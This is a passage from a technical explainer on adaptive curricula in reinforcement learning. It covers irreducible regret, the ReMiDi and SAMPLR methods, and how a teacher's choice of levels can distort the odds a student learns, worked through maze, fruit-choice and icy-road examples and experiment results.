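In the T-mazes, d is 2 when the goal is on the left and −2 when it is on the right, so the average of |d| is 2. At even odds, the average of d is 0 and the formula gives 1. At odds of 90 to 10, the average of d is 1.6 and the formula gives 0.2, as in the table. If one action is at least as good as the other whatever the hidden facts are, the formula's two terms are equal and the irreducible regret is 0.

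A second chance also keeps irreducible regret small. Suppose a student starts in the middle of a corridor, 10 steps from each end, and the goal is out of sight at one end. With the step-dependent maze reward and a limit of 250 steps, walking straight to the goal earns 0.964. A student that tries the wrong end first needs 30 steps and earns 0.892. If the student is equally likely to try either end first, its average regret is 0.036. The T-maze has a regret of 1 because the episode ends at the first mistake.

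The irreducible part weakens the safety guarantee that a policy within ε of minimax regret is also within ε of the best return. If the student can't observe which level it is in, Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove only that such a policy is within ε + g of the best return its information allows, where

g = (smallest achievable worst-case regret over all levels) − (irreducible regret of the deployment mix).

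If the training levels include the T-mazes and the student will work only in ordinary mazes, g is 1 − 0 = 1. No ordinary maze gives a reward above 0.9, so a student that never solves one still satisfies the guarantee. The guarantee would even permit the mouse that runs to the corner and ignores the cheese, because the reward for the cheese is at most 1 and the mouse's regret therefore never exceeds the regret that the T-mazes already impose. Abdel Sadek and colleagues call this a limitation of standard minimax regret and suggest a refinement like the one Beukman and colleagues developed.

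### A cap on returns

Monette and colleagues attribute regret stagnation to "some stochasticity or partial observability", meaning chance or missing information. In a footnote, they say that if returns on a scale from 0 to 1 can't exceed 0.7, regret can't fall below 0.3. They subtract 0.7 from 1, the top of the scale, instead of from Best(θ).

Suppose a policy earns 1 for correctly guessing the face of a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. If the simulator tosses the coin during the episode, always guessing heads earns 0.7 on average and no policy earns more, so Best(θ) is 0.7 and the regret is 0. If the face is instead a hidden parameter, set to heads in seven levels out of ten, always guessing heads still earns 0.7 on average. But Best(θ) is now 1 on every level, so the average regret is 0.3, all irreducible.

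The footnote is therefore right only if the cap comes from missing information. Even then, 0.3 is an average over levels that look alike. On a single level where no policy can exceed 0.7, Best(θ) is 0.7 and regret can reach 0.

Monette and colleagues also estimate regret from the highest single return possible on the level, which gives 1 − 0.7 = 0.3 for both coins. They describe the teacher's updates as unbiased, but this is true only when luck doesn't affect the return.

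### Refining minimax regret

Beukman and colleagues keep minimax regret and add a way to choose among the many policies that satisfy it. They call the new objective Bayesian level-perfect minimax regret (BLP). Their algorithm for it, ReMiDi (Refining Minimax Regret Distributions), plays the regret game several times over a shrinking set of levels. It relies on the history, which is the sequence of everything the student has seen and done so far in an episode.

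1. Train a teacher and a student until they reach an equilibrium of the ordinary regret game.
2. Take the levels that the teacher still chooses, and freeze the student's behaviour on every history that it could encounter in them.
3. Start a new teacher that can choose only from the other levels. Train it and the student to equilibrium again, ignoring any episode whose history matches a frozen one.
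4. Add the new teacher's levels to the frozen set and repeat, until every level has served in some round.

In the example, round one ends with the teacher choosing T-mazes and the student guessing evenly. ReMiDi then freezes that guess. It also excludes any other T-maze with the same view, because such a maze can produce only histories that are already frozen. The next teacher can choose only ordinary mazes, so the highest regret is now in a maze the student can learn to solve. Some levels may overlap only in part. If a large maze opens with the same view as a T-maze, the student must use the frozen guess for its first move but can learn everything after the views diverge.

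The theorems follow from two simple observations. Regret on the frozen levels can't change between rounds, because the student's behaviour there can't change. The highest regret on the remaining levels can't rise, because the student could always keep its previous policy. The final policy is therefore still a minimax regret policy, and each round preserves what the earlier rounds achieved.

These guarantees only prevent the student from getting worse. The highest regret on the remaining levels may stay the same, and the frozen behaviour may keep it above the lowest value an unconstrained policy could reach. Suppose a third maze has the same view as the T-mazes and gives a reward of 0.5 for going left and nothing for going right. The student guesses evenly there too, so its regret is 0.25. Always going left would reduce that regret to 0 but raise the regret in the right-goal T-maze to 2.

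Beukman and colleagues also prove that a BLP policy is consistent with what game theorists call a perfect Bayesian policy. On every history it can reach, it acts as though it held a belief about which level it is in, updated that belief by Bayes' rule and then maximised its expected return. The initial belief matches how often the teacher chooses each level.

Minimising regret afresh at each point in the episode, counting only what the student can still win or lose from there, fails. Beukman and colleagues show why with a bet. The student receives a signal that correctly identifies the level, A or B, 99% of the time, then must bet $100 on one of them. A student that follows the signal wins $98 on average in either level. The best policy for a known level wins $100, so the regret is $2.

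After the signal indicates A, level B is still possible, and minimax regret applied at this point ignores how unlikely that level is. Betting on A has a regret of 0 in level A and 200 in level B, while betting on B has the opposite. The rule therefore leads to even bets, as if no signal had arrived, and a student that follows it has a regret of 100 in both levels instead of 2.

Economists have found the same problem in statistics. Lim and Park (2026), in *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions*, point out that if a decision maker allows every possible set of prior odds, and every state of the world could have produced the data, then every set of odds is still allowed after updating, so the decision maker learns nothing from the data. *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (2013) describes such inconsistency over time as a well-known problem with regret.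 ReMiDi avoids it by changing behaviour only on histories that the earlier teachers and students never produce.

### Experiments with exact regret

Beukman and colleagues deliberately built environments with large irreducible regret, noting that stagnation had not been a major problem in earlier benchmarks. They compared ReMiDi with robust PLR and gave both exact regret as the score, so poor regret estimates can't explain the results. In the larger environments, they also tested a teacher that looks for low returns.

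The smallest test had six one-move levels with two actions each. When every level had a different starting view, training with an ordinary regret-maximising teacher brought regret to 0 on all six. Beukman and colleagues then paired the levels so that the two in each pair looked alike but had opposite best actions. In one pair, the actions earned 1 and −1, as in the T-mazes. In each of the other pairs, one level had stakes of 0.7 and the other had stakes of 0.1.

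The best policy for an unequal pair chooses the high-stakes level's correct action 87.5% of the time, which gives a regret of 0.175 on both levels. The ordinary teacher soon chose only the pair with stakes of 1, and the student never reached the lowest possible regret on the other pairs. With ReMiDi, the student reached it on every pair.

In the T-maze experiment, half of the randomly generated levels were T-mazes. Random differences in their boundaries made each one a separate entry in the store, though they all played identically. The ordinary mazes used the step-dependent reward, which is always less than 1. Robust PLR trained almost entirely on T-mazes, and its students did poorly on a standard set of test mazes. ReMiDi chose T-mazes only in its first round, and its students solved more of the test mazes.

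In another experiment, the teacher could blindfold the student by replacing its observations with zeros. A blindfolded maze has high regret because Best(θ) comes from a policy that happens to walk the shortest path in that maze, which it can do without seeing. Robust PLR trained almost entirely on blindfolded mazes, and ReMiDi again did better. But the students from robust PLR solved many of the test mazes when they could see. Levels with high irreducible regret can evidently teach something useful, at least when the student has time to explore.

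The lever game shows the problem most clearly. The student pulls one of 64 levers, only one of which is correct. In half of the random levels, the student sees which lever is correct and receives 1 for pulling it or −1 for pulling any other. In the rest, the correct lever is hidden and the rewards are 10 and −10.

When the answer is hidden, the student can only guess, so its expected return is 10 × 1/64 − 10 × 63/64, or −9.69. The best policy for the level pulls the correct lever and earns 10, so the regret is 19.69, and no policy can achieve a lower worst-case regret. A student that pulls the wrong lever every time when the answer is visible has a regret of only 2. Hidden-answer levels have nearly ten times the regret of the worst failure on a level the student could learn.

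After training, students from both methods satisfy minimax regret. When the answer was hidden, both sets of students answered correctly about once in 64 attempts, which is the best any policy can do. When the answer was visible, ReMiDi's students were always right, while those from robust PLR were close to random.

The tenfold rewards affect only how soon stagnation begins. If the rewards for hidden answers were also 1 and −1, guessing would have a regret of 1.97. A beginner that pulls levers at random would have the same regret on the visible levels. As soon as it learned anything from them, their regret would fall below 1.97, and the hidden levels would have the highest regret.

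The last experiment used four simulated robots in Brax, a physics simulator, and two types of level that the robot could tell apart. On type A levels, the robot had to walk forward while the level distorted its movements. On type B levels, it had to choose the sign of one component of its action without any clue to which sign was right. A correct choice gave a reward of 10,000, a wrong one gave −10,000, and the episode then ended. Beukman and colleagues couldn't compute the best walking return exactly, so they used the return of a policy trained without distortions. Any error in this figure is tiny compared with the regret of 10,000 from guessing.

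The table shows average walking returns without distortions, over ten training runs.

| Teacher | Ant | Half-Cheetah | Hopper | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust PLR | −50 | −19 | 67 | 126 |
| Low-return teacher | −49 | −16 | 86 | 148 |
| ReMiDi | 257 | 321 | 193 | 344 |

The harm from irreducible regret depends heavily on the size of the hidden reward. If a wrong guess reduced the return by 10 instead of 10,000, the irreducible regret would be 10. The teacher would then keep choosing walking levels until the robot was within 10 of the best return on all of them, a small loss for a robot that can earn 257. The return the student loses to stagnation can't exceed the largest irreducible regret among the training levels, so a few levels with very large irreducible regret do far more harm than many levels with a small amount.

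The experiments show that exact regret can ruin a curriculum and that ReMiDi can fix it, but not that ReMiDi is better than having no adaptive teacher, because Beukman and colleagues did not compare it with domain randomisation. In the T-maze, blindfold and lever experiments, random levels would have given the student useful practice half the time.

### What ReMiDi has to know

To freeze the right behaviour, ReMiDi must determine which histories a set of levels can produce. In these experiments it does this by brute force: for each new level, it replays the student's actions on every level in the earlier stores and checks whether the observations match. In the maze experiments ReMiDi kept four stores of 256 levels each, so in the last round each new level required up to 768 comparisons.

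This works because every environment in the study is deterministic. For random environments, Beukman and colleagues suggest making the random seed part of the level. But that fixes every random outcome in advance, and ReMiDi must then devote part of a round to luck that an exact teacher would have ignored. Their alternative, which they haven't tested, is to learn a model of how likely a history is under each earlier teacher, and to treat the history as new if its probability is below some threshold.

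Exact matching also counts differences that are irrelevant to the decision. Suppose every T-maze has a visible pattern of scratches on the wall, unrelated to the position of the goal. A T-maze with a new pattern would be distinguishable from all the earlier ones, so ReMiDi would admit it to the next round, where its regret of 1 would again exceed that of every ordinary maze. With thousands of patterns, four rounds might all go to T-mazes. The method needs a way to identify histories that differ only in irrelevant details, and comparing observations can't provide it.

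ReMiDi also needs to reach an equilibrium in every round, and even one is hard to reach. In theory it might need as many rounds as there are levels. Beukman and colleagues ran four rounds for the mazes and two for the levers and robots, and ended each round after a fixed amount of training. Two rounds are enough when a designer has included a single family of unlearnable levels, but the student may need more when there are several families with different amounts of regret. If a round ends too early, ReMiDi freezes the student's half-learned behaviour.

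Even the freezing is approximate. The algorithm as described keeps a separate policy for each round, but the experiments trained one neural network, using only the parts of episodes that differed from earlier levels. Those updates can still change what the network does elsewhere. Beukman and colleagues suggest occasionally returning to the earlier stores so that the student doesn't forget, but they didn't do this.

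Finally, ReMiDi preserves the guess itself. Lim and Park explain that a minimax regret rule is the best reply to the least favourable odds an opponent could set, which may differ from the odds the decision maker believes. In the T-mazes, as with the fixed coin, the least favourable odds are even, so the frozen guess earns 0 on average even if the goal is nearly always on the left when the student is deployed.

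## How a curriculum teaches the wrong odds

ReMiDi's even guess doesn't reflect the true odds because regret doesn't measure how often each kind of level occurs outside training. Jiang and colleagues (2022) treat this as the main danger of an adaptive curriculum. When the student can't work out a hidden factor, its best action depends on how common each value of that factor is, and a teacher that picks levels changes how common each value appears.

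The ground-truth distribution is the set of frequencies in deployment. "Curriculum-induced covariate shift" (CICS) takes its name from statistics, where covariate shift means a model's inputs are distributed differently in training and in use. Every adaptive teacher causes some shift because it works by changing the mix of levels, but the shift matters only if it changes what the student ought to do.

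### The odds inside a value estimate

Suppose the student is partway through an episode and has the history τ. The value of continuing with policy π is an average over all the levels the student might be in:

V(π | τ) = sum over θ of P(θ | τ) × V(π | τ, θ).

Here V(π | τ, θ) is the expected remaining return if the level is θ, and P(θ | τ) is the probability that it is θ, given the history. Bayes' rule says where that probability comes from:

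P(θ | τ) is proportional to P(θ) × P(τ | θ).

P(τ | θ) is the probability that level θ produces the observations in τ when the student takes the actions in τ. The simulator's rules determine this probability, and the rules and the policy together determine V(π | τ, θ). The teacher controls only P(θ), the share of training levels with parameters θ. In deployment, the ground-truth share replaces it. Jiang and colleagues call CICS problematic if, for some history, the best policy under the teacher's shares differs from the best policy under the ground-truth shares.

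The student's value function learns the average return that followed similar histories in training, rather than carrying out this calculation. Each level counts toward that average in proportion to how often the teacher supplied it.

A student trained on the wrong odds is still misled after seeing a clue, unless the clue is conclusive. Suppose one road in 20 is icy in deployment, but the teacher makes one road in two icy. The true odds of ice are 1 to 19, and the training odds are 1 to 1. The student then sees frost on the verge, which is 19 times as likely beside an icy road as beside a dry one. Bayes' rule multiplies both odds by 19, so the true probability of ice is now 50%, but the student has learned to expect ice 95% of the time. The student's odds are still 19 times too high, as they were before the clue.

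### Visible walls and invisible ice

Jiang and colleagues show that a shift is harmless when two conditions both hold. The first is that the history determines the parameter, so that P(θ | τ) is 1 for one level and 0 for all others. The sum then has a single nonzero term, which does not depend on the teacher's shares.

The second condition is that training and deployment include the same levels, even if in different proportions. A student may recognise a level at once and still fail it if the teacher never supplied anything like it. Regret stagnation breaks this condition because the teacher stops supplying ordinary mazes. Jiang and colleagues assume that the condition holds and study the harm that remains, so they mostly diagnose different failures from Beukman and colleagues.

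Adding levels can also break the second condition. If every T-maze in deployment has its goal on the left, the student can infer where the goal is from seeing a T-maze. If the teacher adds T-mazes with the goal on the right, the same view becomes ambiguous in training.

Walls that the student can see meet the first condition. A student facing a wall has to go round it, whether the teacher puts walls there in 1% of levels or in 90%. For the same reason, CICS does not affect methods that choose goals for a student to practise, provided the student can observe its goal. This is also why Abdel Sadek and colleagues could prove a guarantee that holds for every deployment mix when the student observes the level. They also prove the converse, that with a visible level, a policy within ε of the best return on every possible mix must be within ε of minimax regret.

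In the mazes of Dennis and colleagues, however, the student sees only 25 tiles at a time. A wall beyond those tiles is an aleatoric parameter until the student sees it, so whether a parameter is aleatoric depends on where the student is in the episode. If the teacher puts most dead ends on the left, the student will learn to try the right first. A wrong first turn usually does little harm, because the student can walk back.

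A driver gets no such chance with invisible ice. Suppose driving fast earns 10 on a dry road and loses 40 on an icy one, while driving slowly earns 5 on either. Fast driving is better as long as fewer than 10% of roads are icy. At the true rate of 5%, fast driving averages 7.5. In training, where half the roads are icy, it averages −15, so the student learns to drive slowly everywhere and gives up 2.5 per trip in deployment.

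The shift does no harm once the driver has seen the frost, because the true probability of ice is then 50% and driving slowly is right under either set of odds. The teacher could also raise the rate of ice from 5% to 8% without harm, since driving fast would still be better. Meeting the two conditions is enough to make a shift harmless, but a shift that fails the first does damage only if it changes the odds enough to change the best action.

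A teacher can also make the student too bold. When Jiang and colleagues trained a simulated car on tracks with hidden ice, the car encountered less ice under robust PLR than under domain randomisation.

### The apple and the banana

Jiang and colleagues built a task called Stochastic Fruit Choice to isolate the effect of wrong odds. It runs in MiniHack, a toolkit for making small levels with the rules of the computer game NetHack. The student crosses up to eight rooms and finds an apple and a banana in the last one. Only one of them is correct, and the student can't see which. The reward is 3 for eating the apple when it is correct, 10 for eating the banana when it is correct, and 0 for eating the wrong fruit. Eating either one ends the episode, which lasts at most 250 steps.

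The apple is correct with probability q, which is 0.7 in deployment. Always eating the apple earns 0.7 × 3 = 2.1 on average, and always eating the banana earns 0.3 × 10 = 3.0, so the banana is the better choice even though it is usually wrong. The apple becomes better when 3q exceeds 10(1 − q), or when q is above 10/13 (about 0.77).

Now suppose the teacher supplies levels in which the apple is correct 80% of the time. In training, the apple earns 2.4 and the banana 2.0, so the student learns to eat the apple. In deployment, the student then earns 2.1 instead of the 3.0 it would get from the banana. This shift of ten percentage points reduces the student's return by 30%, and a shift of eight would have had the same effect.

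The regret game has a different solution. A student that eats the banana with probability b has a regret of 3b when the apple is correct and 10(1 − b) when the banana is. The student minimizes the larger of the two by choosing b = 10/13, where both are about 2.3. At equilibrium, the teacher makes the apple correct in 10/13 of levels, so both fruits give the student the same expected regret. The table gives the average return of each policy for different values of q, assuming the student always reaches the last room.

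| Policy | q = 0.3 | q = 0.5 | q = 0.7 | q = 0.8 | q = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the banana | 7.0 | 5.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Always the apple | 0.9 | 1.5 | 2.1 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Minimax regret (banana 10/13 of the time) | 5.6 | 4.2 | 2.8 | 2.1 | 0.7 |

The minimax regret policy is a reasonable choice for a designer who has no idea what q is. It never falls more than 2.3 short of the better fruit, whereas always eating the banana can fall 3 short and always eating the apple 10 short. But a designer who knows that q is 0.7 has no reason to choose the minimax regret policy, which earns 2.8, when another policy earns 3.0.

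### Two hundred million steps of fruit

The task also needs a curriculum, because reaching the fruit is hard. Locked doors separate the rooms, and the student has to kick each door a random number of times to open it. Kicking a wall by mistake reduces the student's health, and enough mistakes kill it. Levels with one or two rooms let the student learn to kick doors before it tries levels with eight.

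Jiang and colleagues compared three teachers, training students for 200 million steps with ten runs per teacher. Domain randomisation drew the rooms and the fruit at random, with the apple correct 70% of the time. Robust PLR chose levels by score, so it could favour particular rooms and a particular correct fruit. The third teacher was robust PLR without control of the fruit, which the simulator drew for each level at the true odds.

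Students trained with domain randomisation levelled off at a return of about 1.0, while the best policy earns 3.0. They trained with the right odds but struggled to learn the rooms. Students trained with ordinary robust PLR did worst. After 200 million steps, neither group had learned to eat the banana consistently. Students of the third teacher did best. They solved levels with more rooms, and they chose the banana whenever they solved a level.

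The two versions of robust PLR used the same score and differed only in who controlled the fruit, so that difference must explain the gap between them. The comparison with domain randomisation shows that success also required an adaptive choice of rooms, not just true odds for the fruit.

Ordinary robust PLR did worse than the equilibrium of the regret game can explain. At q = 0.7, a student at equilibrium that always reached the fruit would lose only 0.2. But training never settled at the equilibrium. The share of levels in which the apple was correct swung widely, and the better fruit kept switching with it. Jiang and colleagues had expected this from a teacher that maximises regret. A student that always eats the banana has a regret of 3 on apple levels and 0 on banana levels, so the teacher supplies apple levels. Once these exceed 10/13 of training, the student learns to eat the apple.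 Its regret is then 10 on banana levels, so the teacher switches back to banana levels.

They repeated the experiment with q at 0.5 and 0.3. The harm to robust PLR shrank as q moved away from 10/13, which they attribute to the larger shift needed to change which fruit is better. At equilibrium, the loss would instead have grown, from 0.2 at q = 0.7 to 1.4 at q = 0.3. The results therefore suggest that the swings caused the damage. They also mean the main experiment used odds at which robust PLR is especially vulnerable.

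This explanation is incomplete because the teacher scored levels by PVL, which can rank these levels in the opposite order from regret. For example, a student that always eats the banana and correctly predicts an average of 3.0 earns 7 more than predicted on a banana level and 3 less on an apple level. PVL counts the shortfall as 0, so it ranks the banana levels higher, even though the student has no regret on them. The experiment shows that this teacher distorted the odds, but a teacher using exact regret might have distorted them differently.

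### How much wrong odds can cost

The loss from training on the wrong odds has a simple bound. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of levels. It is 0.1 when apples have a probability of 70% in one distribution and 80% in the other. If returns lie between 0 and 10, a shift of 0.1 can change a fixed policy's average return by at most 0.1 × 10 = 1. The difference between two policies' average returns can then change by at most 2, so a student that picks the best policy for the training odds loses at most 2 in deployment. In the fruit task it loses 0.9.

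Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, prove a related result for a learner that makes several choices in the same environment and observes a reward after each. Their learner uses Thompson sampling: it draws one possible environment from its current beliefs and takes the best action for that one. If it starts with the wrong odds, then compared with the same learner given the right odds,

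loss ≤ 2 × H² × (total variation) × B,

where H is the number of choices and B is the largest possible gap between the average rewards of two actions. With one choice of fruit, this also gives 2. They show that, apart from a constant factor, no bound of this form can be tighter in the worst case.

The bound grows with H, but a long run of choices can also give the learner time to correct its beliefs. Simchowitz and colleagues note that, over a very long horizon, the starting odds need only give the true environment a tiny probability, known as a "grain of truth". This agrees with the two conditions for a harmless shift. The grain of truth means that training covered the case, and a long history eventually lets the learner identify which case it is in.

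If the student could eat 100 fruits in the same level, it would learn from its first bite which fruit was correct. Starting with the apple instead of the banana would still reduce its total reward by 0.9 on average, but that total would be about 508. Wrong odds do the most harm when the student must commit to a choice before it learns anything, as in the fruit task and the T-mazes.

### Drawing hidden factors at their true rates

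Jiang and colleagues call the remedy in the fruit experiment naive grounding. Grounding means making training reflect the ground-truth distribution. In the naive version, the teacher still proposes levels, but the simulator redraws the hidden factors for each level at their true rates.

The simulator also has to redraw the fruit on every replay. If it drew the fruit once and saved it with the level, the teacher could fill its store with levels that had one particular fruit, and the odds would shift again.

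Redrawing the fruit also changes the regret, because the fruit is no longer fixed within a level. When the fruit is part of the level, Best(θ) averages 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 10 = 5.1, so even a student that earns 3.0 has an average regret of 2.1. When the simulator redraws the fruit, no policy can average more than 3.0 on any level, so the same student's regret is 0. Naive grounding therefore removes the irreducible regret that comes from the fruit.

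It doesn't correct the regret estimate. The student still earns 7 more than predicted in 30% of episodes, so PVL averages about 2.1 at the final choice on levels where nothing is left to learn. In the fruit experiment, the teacher moved on to levels with more rooms despite this error.

Naive grounding requires the designer to know which factors are hidden and how common they are. The rules of a game of chance give the exact odds, and for other tasks there may be records. Jiang and colleagues warn that an estimate of the ground truth may be biased, for example about who a system's users are, and that the student will then inherit the bias. A designer who believed the apple was correct 80% of the time would teach the student to eat the apple, just as a distorted curriculum would.

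### Rare dangers stay rare

In the fruit task, giving up control of the hidden factor does no harm. The correct fruit affects only the last reward, so a level with a rare fruit offers no special practice. Ice, however, changes what happens along the way, and a driver has to learn to recover from a skid. If 5% of roads are icy, a student needs about 20,000 roads to meet 1,000 icy ones. The student would need only about 2,000 if the teacher could make half the roads icy, but naive grounding doesn't allow that.

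Rare cases also have little weight in an average. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a version of this for a student that learns the wrong goal. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and a share α of the training levels distinguishes the right goal from the wrong one. If training only gets within ε of the best average return, and α is no larger than ε, the learned policy may pursue the wrong goal wherever the two differ. By the same arithmetic, if 1% of roads are icy, a driver that crashes on every icy road loses at most 0.01 of average return.

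Their experiments suggest how common revealing levels must be for mice to learn the right goal. They trained mice in three kinds of maze and varied the share of revealing levels from 0.001% to 10%. Under domain randomisation, which kept that share fixed, the mice pursued the wrong goal in two of the mazes until the share reached about 10%. In the third, where the mouse could mistake a dish for its goal, 1% was enough. Below that threshold, much longer training helped only slightly. Regret-based teachers usually raised the share of revealing levels, and in the maze with cheese in the corner, mice trained by any of these teachers learned the right goal at 1%.

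The mice could see the whole maze, including the cheese, so the teachers could show them any number of rare levels without teaching them the wrong odds. But when the ice is invisible, extra practice on the rare case brings back the distortion that naive grounding was meant to prevent.

Driving researchers face a similar choice. Mei, Nie and colleagues (2026) say in *From Attacks to Curricula* that accidents are too rare for recorded traffic alone to train or test a self-driving system, so developers generate dangerous scenes. Many generators only look for collisions, and training on their scenes can make a car overcautious and worse in normal traffic, much as a driver would be if it had learned to expect too much ice.

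Mei and colleagues instead blame scenes in which no manoeuvre avoids the crash, so that every action brings the same heavy penalty and the car learns nothing about which is better. Such scenes would remain unsolvable even if the odds of a hidden factor were corrected, so the two problems need separate fixes. An overcautious driver is therefore weak evidence of CICS unless the researchers also measure how often the hidden danger appeared in training.

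Jiang and colleagues want to keep the extra practice on ice without skewing the student's expectations. Their method lets the teacher choose icy roads, but applies the true odds when the student learns from each step, using simulated "fictitious transitions".

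## Correcting what the agent learns from each step

Jiang and colleagues call this method Sample-Matched PLR, or SAMPLR. It adds a correction to robust PLR. The teacher still stores and replays whole levels, including their hidden ice. The student drives on those levels but learns from rewards and next states generated by a second simulator.

### One step in two simulators

Each step of training goes like this:

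1. The student chooses an action from its real history τ, which includes what it sees now.
2. A belief model draws a hidden state from the posterior, which is the probability of each possible hidden state given τ and the true odds.
3. A second simulator copies everything else from the real one, such as the car's position and speed, inserts the drawn hidden state and applies the student's action. It returns a fictitious reward and a fictitious next state.
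4. The learning algorithm updates the student with these two results.
5. The real simulator applies the same action to the real road, which adds one step to the student's history.

In the driving example, the student gains 10 by going fast on a dry road but loses 40 on an icy one. One road in 20 is icy in deployment, but half are in training. The current training road is icy, but the student sees ordinary tarmac and drives fast. With no visible sign of ice, the belief model draws ice only 5% of the time, so the second simulator's rewards for driving fast average 7.5. The student therefore learns to drive fast, which is the right policy for deployment, despite the extra ice in training.

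Meanwhile, the real car skids. The skid is now part of the history and reveals the ice, so the belief model always samples ice from then on. The student therefore gets practice at recovering from skids, which is rare under naive grounding.

The same action makes sense in both simulators because they look the same to the student. The student acts on the real observation in the paper's main text and on the fictitious state in an appendix, but this makes no difference when the ice is invisible.

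### The objective and the update

SAMPLR's objective is

U_D(π) = average of U(π | τ) over histories τ drawn from D.

D is the distribution of histories the student encounters in training. U(π | τ) is the expected return from following policy π after history τ, when the hidden factors follow their true probabilities given τ. The teacher can change D, and with it the situations the student practises, but not U(π | τ), which determines the best action in each situation.

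The update uses the prediction error from positive value loss (PVL), computed on fictitious results:

δ_t = r′_t + γV(s′_{t+1}) − V(s′_t).

The primes mark fictitious rewards and states. Jiang and colleagues print the two value terms in the opposite order and omit γ. Their order must be a mistake, because it would penalise an action for leading to a better state.

The learning algorithm also adds discounted errors from later steps, with a weight λ of 0.9 in the driving experiment. Those later steps start from real histories, which reflect the teacher's odds. Suppose the reward arrives one step after the skid. If the value function already predicts −40 after a skid and 10 otherwise, the later errors average 0 and add no bias. If it is untrained and predicts 0 everywhere, the whole reward enters through the later error, and half of those steps follow a real skid. With λ at 1 and no discounting,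 driving fast would then seem to be worth −15, just as it does without the correction. The bias shrinks as the value function improves, so SAMPLR fully corrects the odds only once the value function is accurate.

### What the proofs need from the teacher

A policy is Bayes-optimal if its expected return under the true odds is the highest possible given its information. Jiang and colleagues first prove that a policy maximising U_D is Bayes-optimal on every history that occurs in training. The policy can respond differently to each history, so the best action after one doesn't depend on how often the others occur.

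This result doesn't apply to histories that never occur in training. Beukman and colleagues object that SAMPLR assumes the teacher's levels and the deployment levels cover the same situations, whereas a regret-maximising teacher may supply only T-mazes. The student could then be Bayes-optimal in the T-mazes but perform very poorly in every ordinary maze.

A second theorem, about what Jiang and colleagues call robust ε-Bayes optimality, would rule this out. This standard requires the student to be within ε of the best policy on every level that can occur in deployment, with outcomes still weighted by their true probabilities. Ordinary ε-Bayes optimality only limits the average loss, so if 1% of roads are icy, a student could satisfy it while losing 100ε on each icy road. The robust version requires the student to respond well once a skid has revealed the ice, however rare skids are, but not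 to anticipate ice it can't see.

The proof has two steps. For a given level, let the gap be the return of the best policy at the true odds minus the student's return, also at the true odds. Then, for any level θ,

gap on θ ≤ gap on the teacher's levels ≤ ε.

The second inequality is the theorem's assumption that the student has learned the teacher's levels to within ε. The first holds only if the teacher chooses the levels where the gap is largest. This gap, which can be called grounded regret, differs from ordinary regret, which compares the student with the best policy for each level.

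If the goals in the T-mazes are equally often on the left and right in deployment, a student that guesses left and right equally often has a grounded regret of 0 on those mazes. A teacher that maximises ordinary regret still picks them, and the first inequality fails for an ordinary maze that the student never solves, where the gap is 0.9. Maximising grounded regret would make the teacher pick the unsolved maze instead, so exact grounded regret would resolve the objection about missing levels.

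Another weak point in the proof is that it compares both policies on the student's histories, while robust optimality is defined by how each policy performs on its own histories. The two comparisons agree at the start of an episode, when every policy has the same history, but they can differ later because a better policy may reach situations that the student never sees.

### Black ice on Formula 1 tracks

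Jiang and colleagues tested SAMPLR in a racing game in which the student sees the track from above as an image. Visiting every tile earns 1,000 points in total, and each time step subtracts 0.1 points. Some tiles have black ice, which the student can't see, and it can't accelerate or brake on them.

Each training track has its own probability q that a tile is icy, drawn from a Beta(1, 15) distribution. The average q is 1/16, or about 6%. Only about one track in 28 has a q above 0.2, and only about one in 2,100 has a q above 0.4.

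This distribution makes the exact posterior easy to calculate. After N₊ icy tiles and N₋ dry ones, the posterior for q is Beta(1 + N₊, 15 + N₋), whose average is (1 + N₊)/(16 + N₊ + N₋). Suppose the teacher chooses a track where q is 0.6, and 12 of the first 20 tiles are icy. The average rises from 6% to 13/36, or 36%. The second simulator redraws the tiles ahead from this posterior, so the fictitious track becomes icier as evidence of ice accumulates.

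Students trained for 5 million steps, with ten runs per method. Jiang and colleagues then tested them on Formula 1 tracks, which were longer and more complex than the training tracks. The table shows average returns.

| Ice on the test tracks | Domain randomisation | Robust PLR | Naive grounding | SAMPLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True odds, q from Beta(1, 15) | 581 | 543 | 618 | 616 |
| q = 0.2 | 332 | 323 | 363 | 393 |
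| q = 0.4 | 95 | 43 | 75 | 195 |
| q = 0.6 | −76 | −115 | −79 | −1 |
| q = 0.8 | −131 | −151 | −139 | −111 |

At the true odds of ice, control over the ice didn't improve SAMPLR's average performance over naive grounding. The extra practice on ice didn't make the student too cautious either. SAMPLR did help on very icy tracks, which are extremely rare in deployment. At q = 0.4, its students earned 195, compared with 75 for naive grounding. SAMPLR took 42 hours per run, compared with 24 for the other methods. The extra time makes sense if failure in rare conditions matters despite having little effect on the average.

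Jiang and colleagues report that SAMPLR's improvement at q = 0.4 was significant at p < 0.001. But SAMPLR's lead of 100 over domain randomisation has a standard error of about 42 across the runs, which would normally give a p-value of about 0.04. The improvement is probably real, but the evidence is weaker than the reported p-value implies.

The students also lacked memory, which the proofs assume they have. The network Jiang and colleagues describe for this task processes only the current image, so it can't count icy tiles as the belief model does. A student without memory must respond the same way to many different histories, and the teacher determines how common each history is. Some of the teacher's extra ice can therefore still affect the student's expectations. The return of 616 suggests that this did little harm at the true odds, but it might explain part of SAMPLR's advantage on icy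 tracks.

Ordinary robust PLR did worst in every row, and its students had encountered less ice than those trained with domain randomisation. Jiang and colleagues suggest that regret was higher on dry tracks because returns there are larger. For example, a student that earns 70% of the possible return has a regret of 270 on a dry track worth 900, but only 30 on an icy track worth 100. The teacher then favours the dry track, even though the icy one is less predictable. A regret-based teacher can thus make a condition too common or too rare in training, depending on the returns available in each condition.

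### Whether the teacher improves too

SAMPLR's students met more ice per tile than those trained with the other methods, although the teacher still ranked levels by PVL. The difference arose because SAMPLR also computes PVL from fictitious transitions, which changes the errors that go into the score. This removes one way of distorting the odds. With the fixed coin, for instance, the second simulator redraws the face, so the heads and tails levels have the same expected score and the teacher has no basis for favoring either.

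But the redraw also turns the fixed coin into the tossed coin, and PVL still ranks the tossed coin above the buttons that the student gets right 90% of the time.

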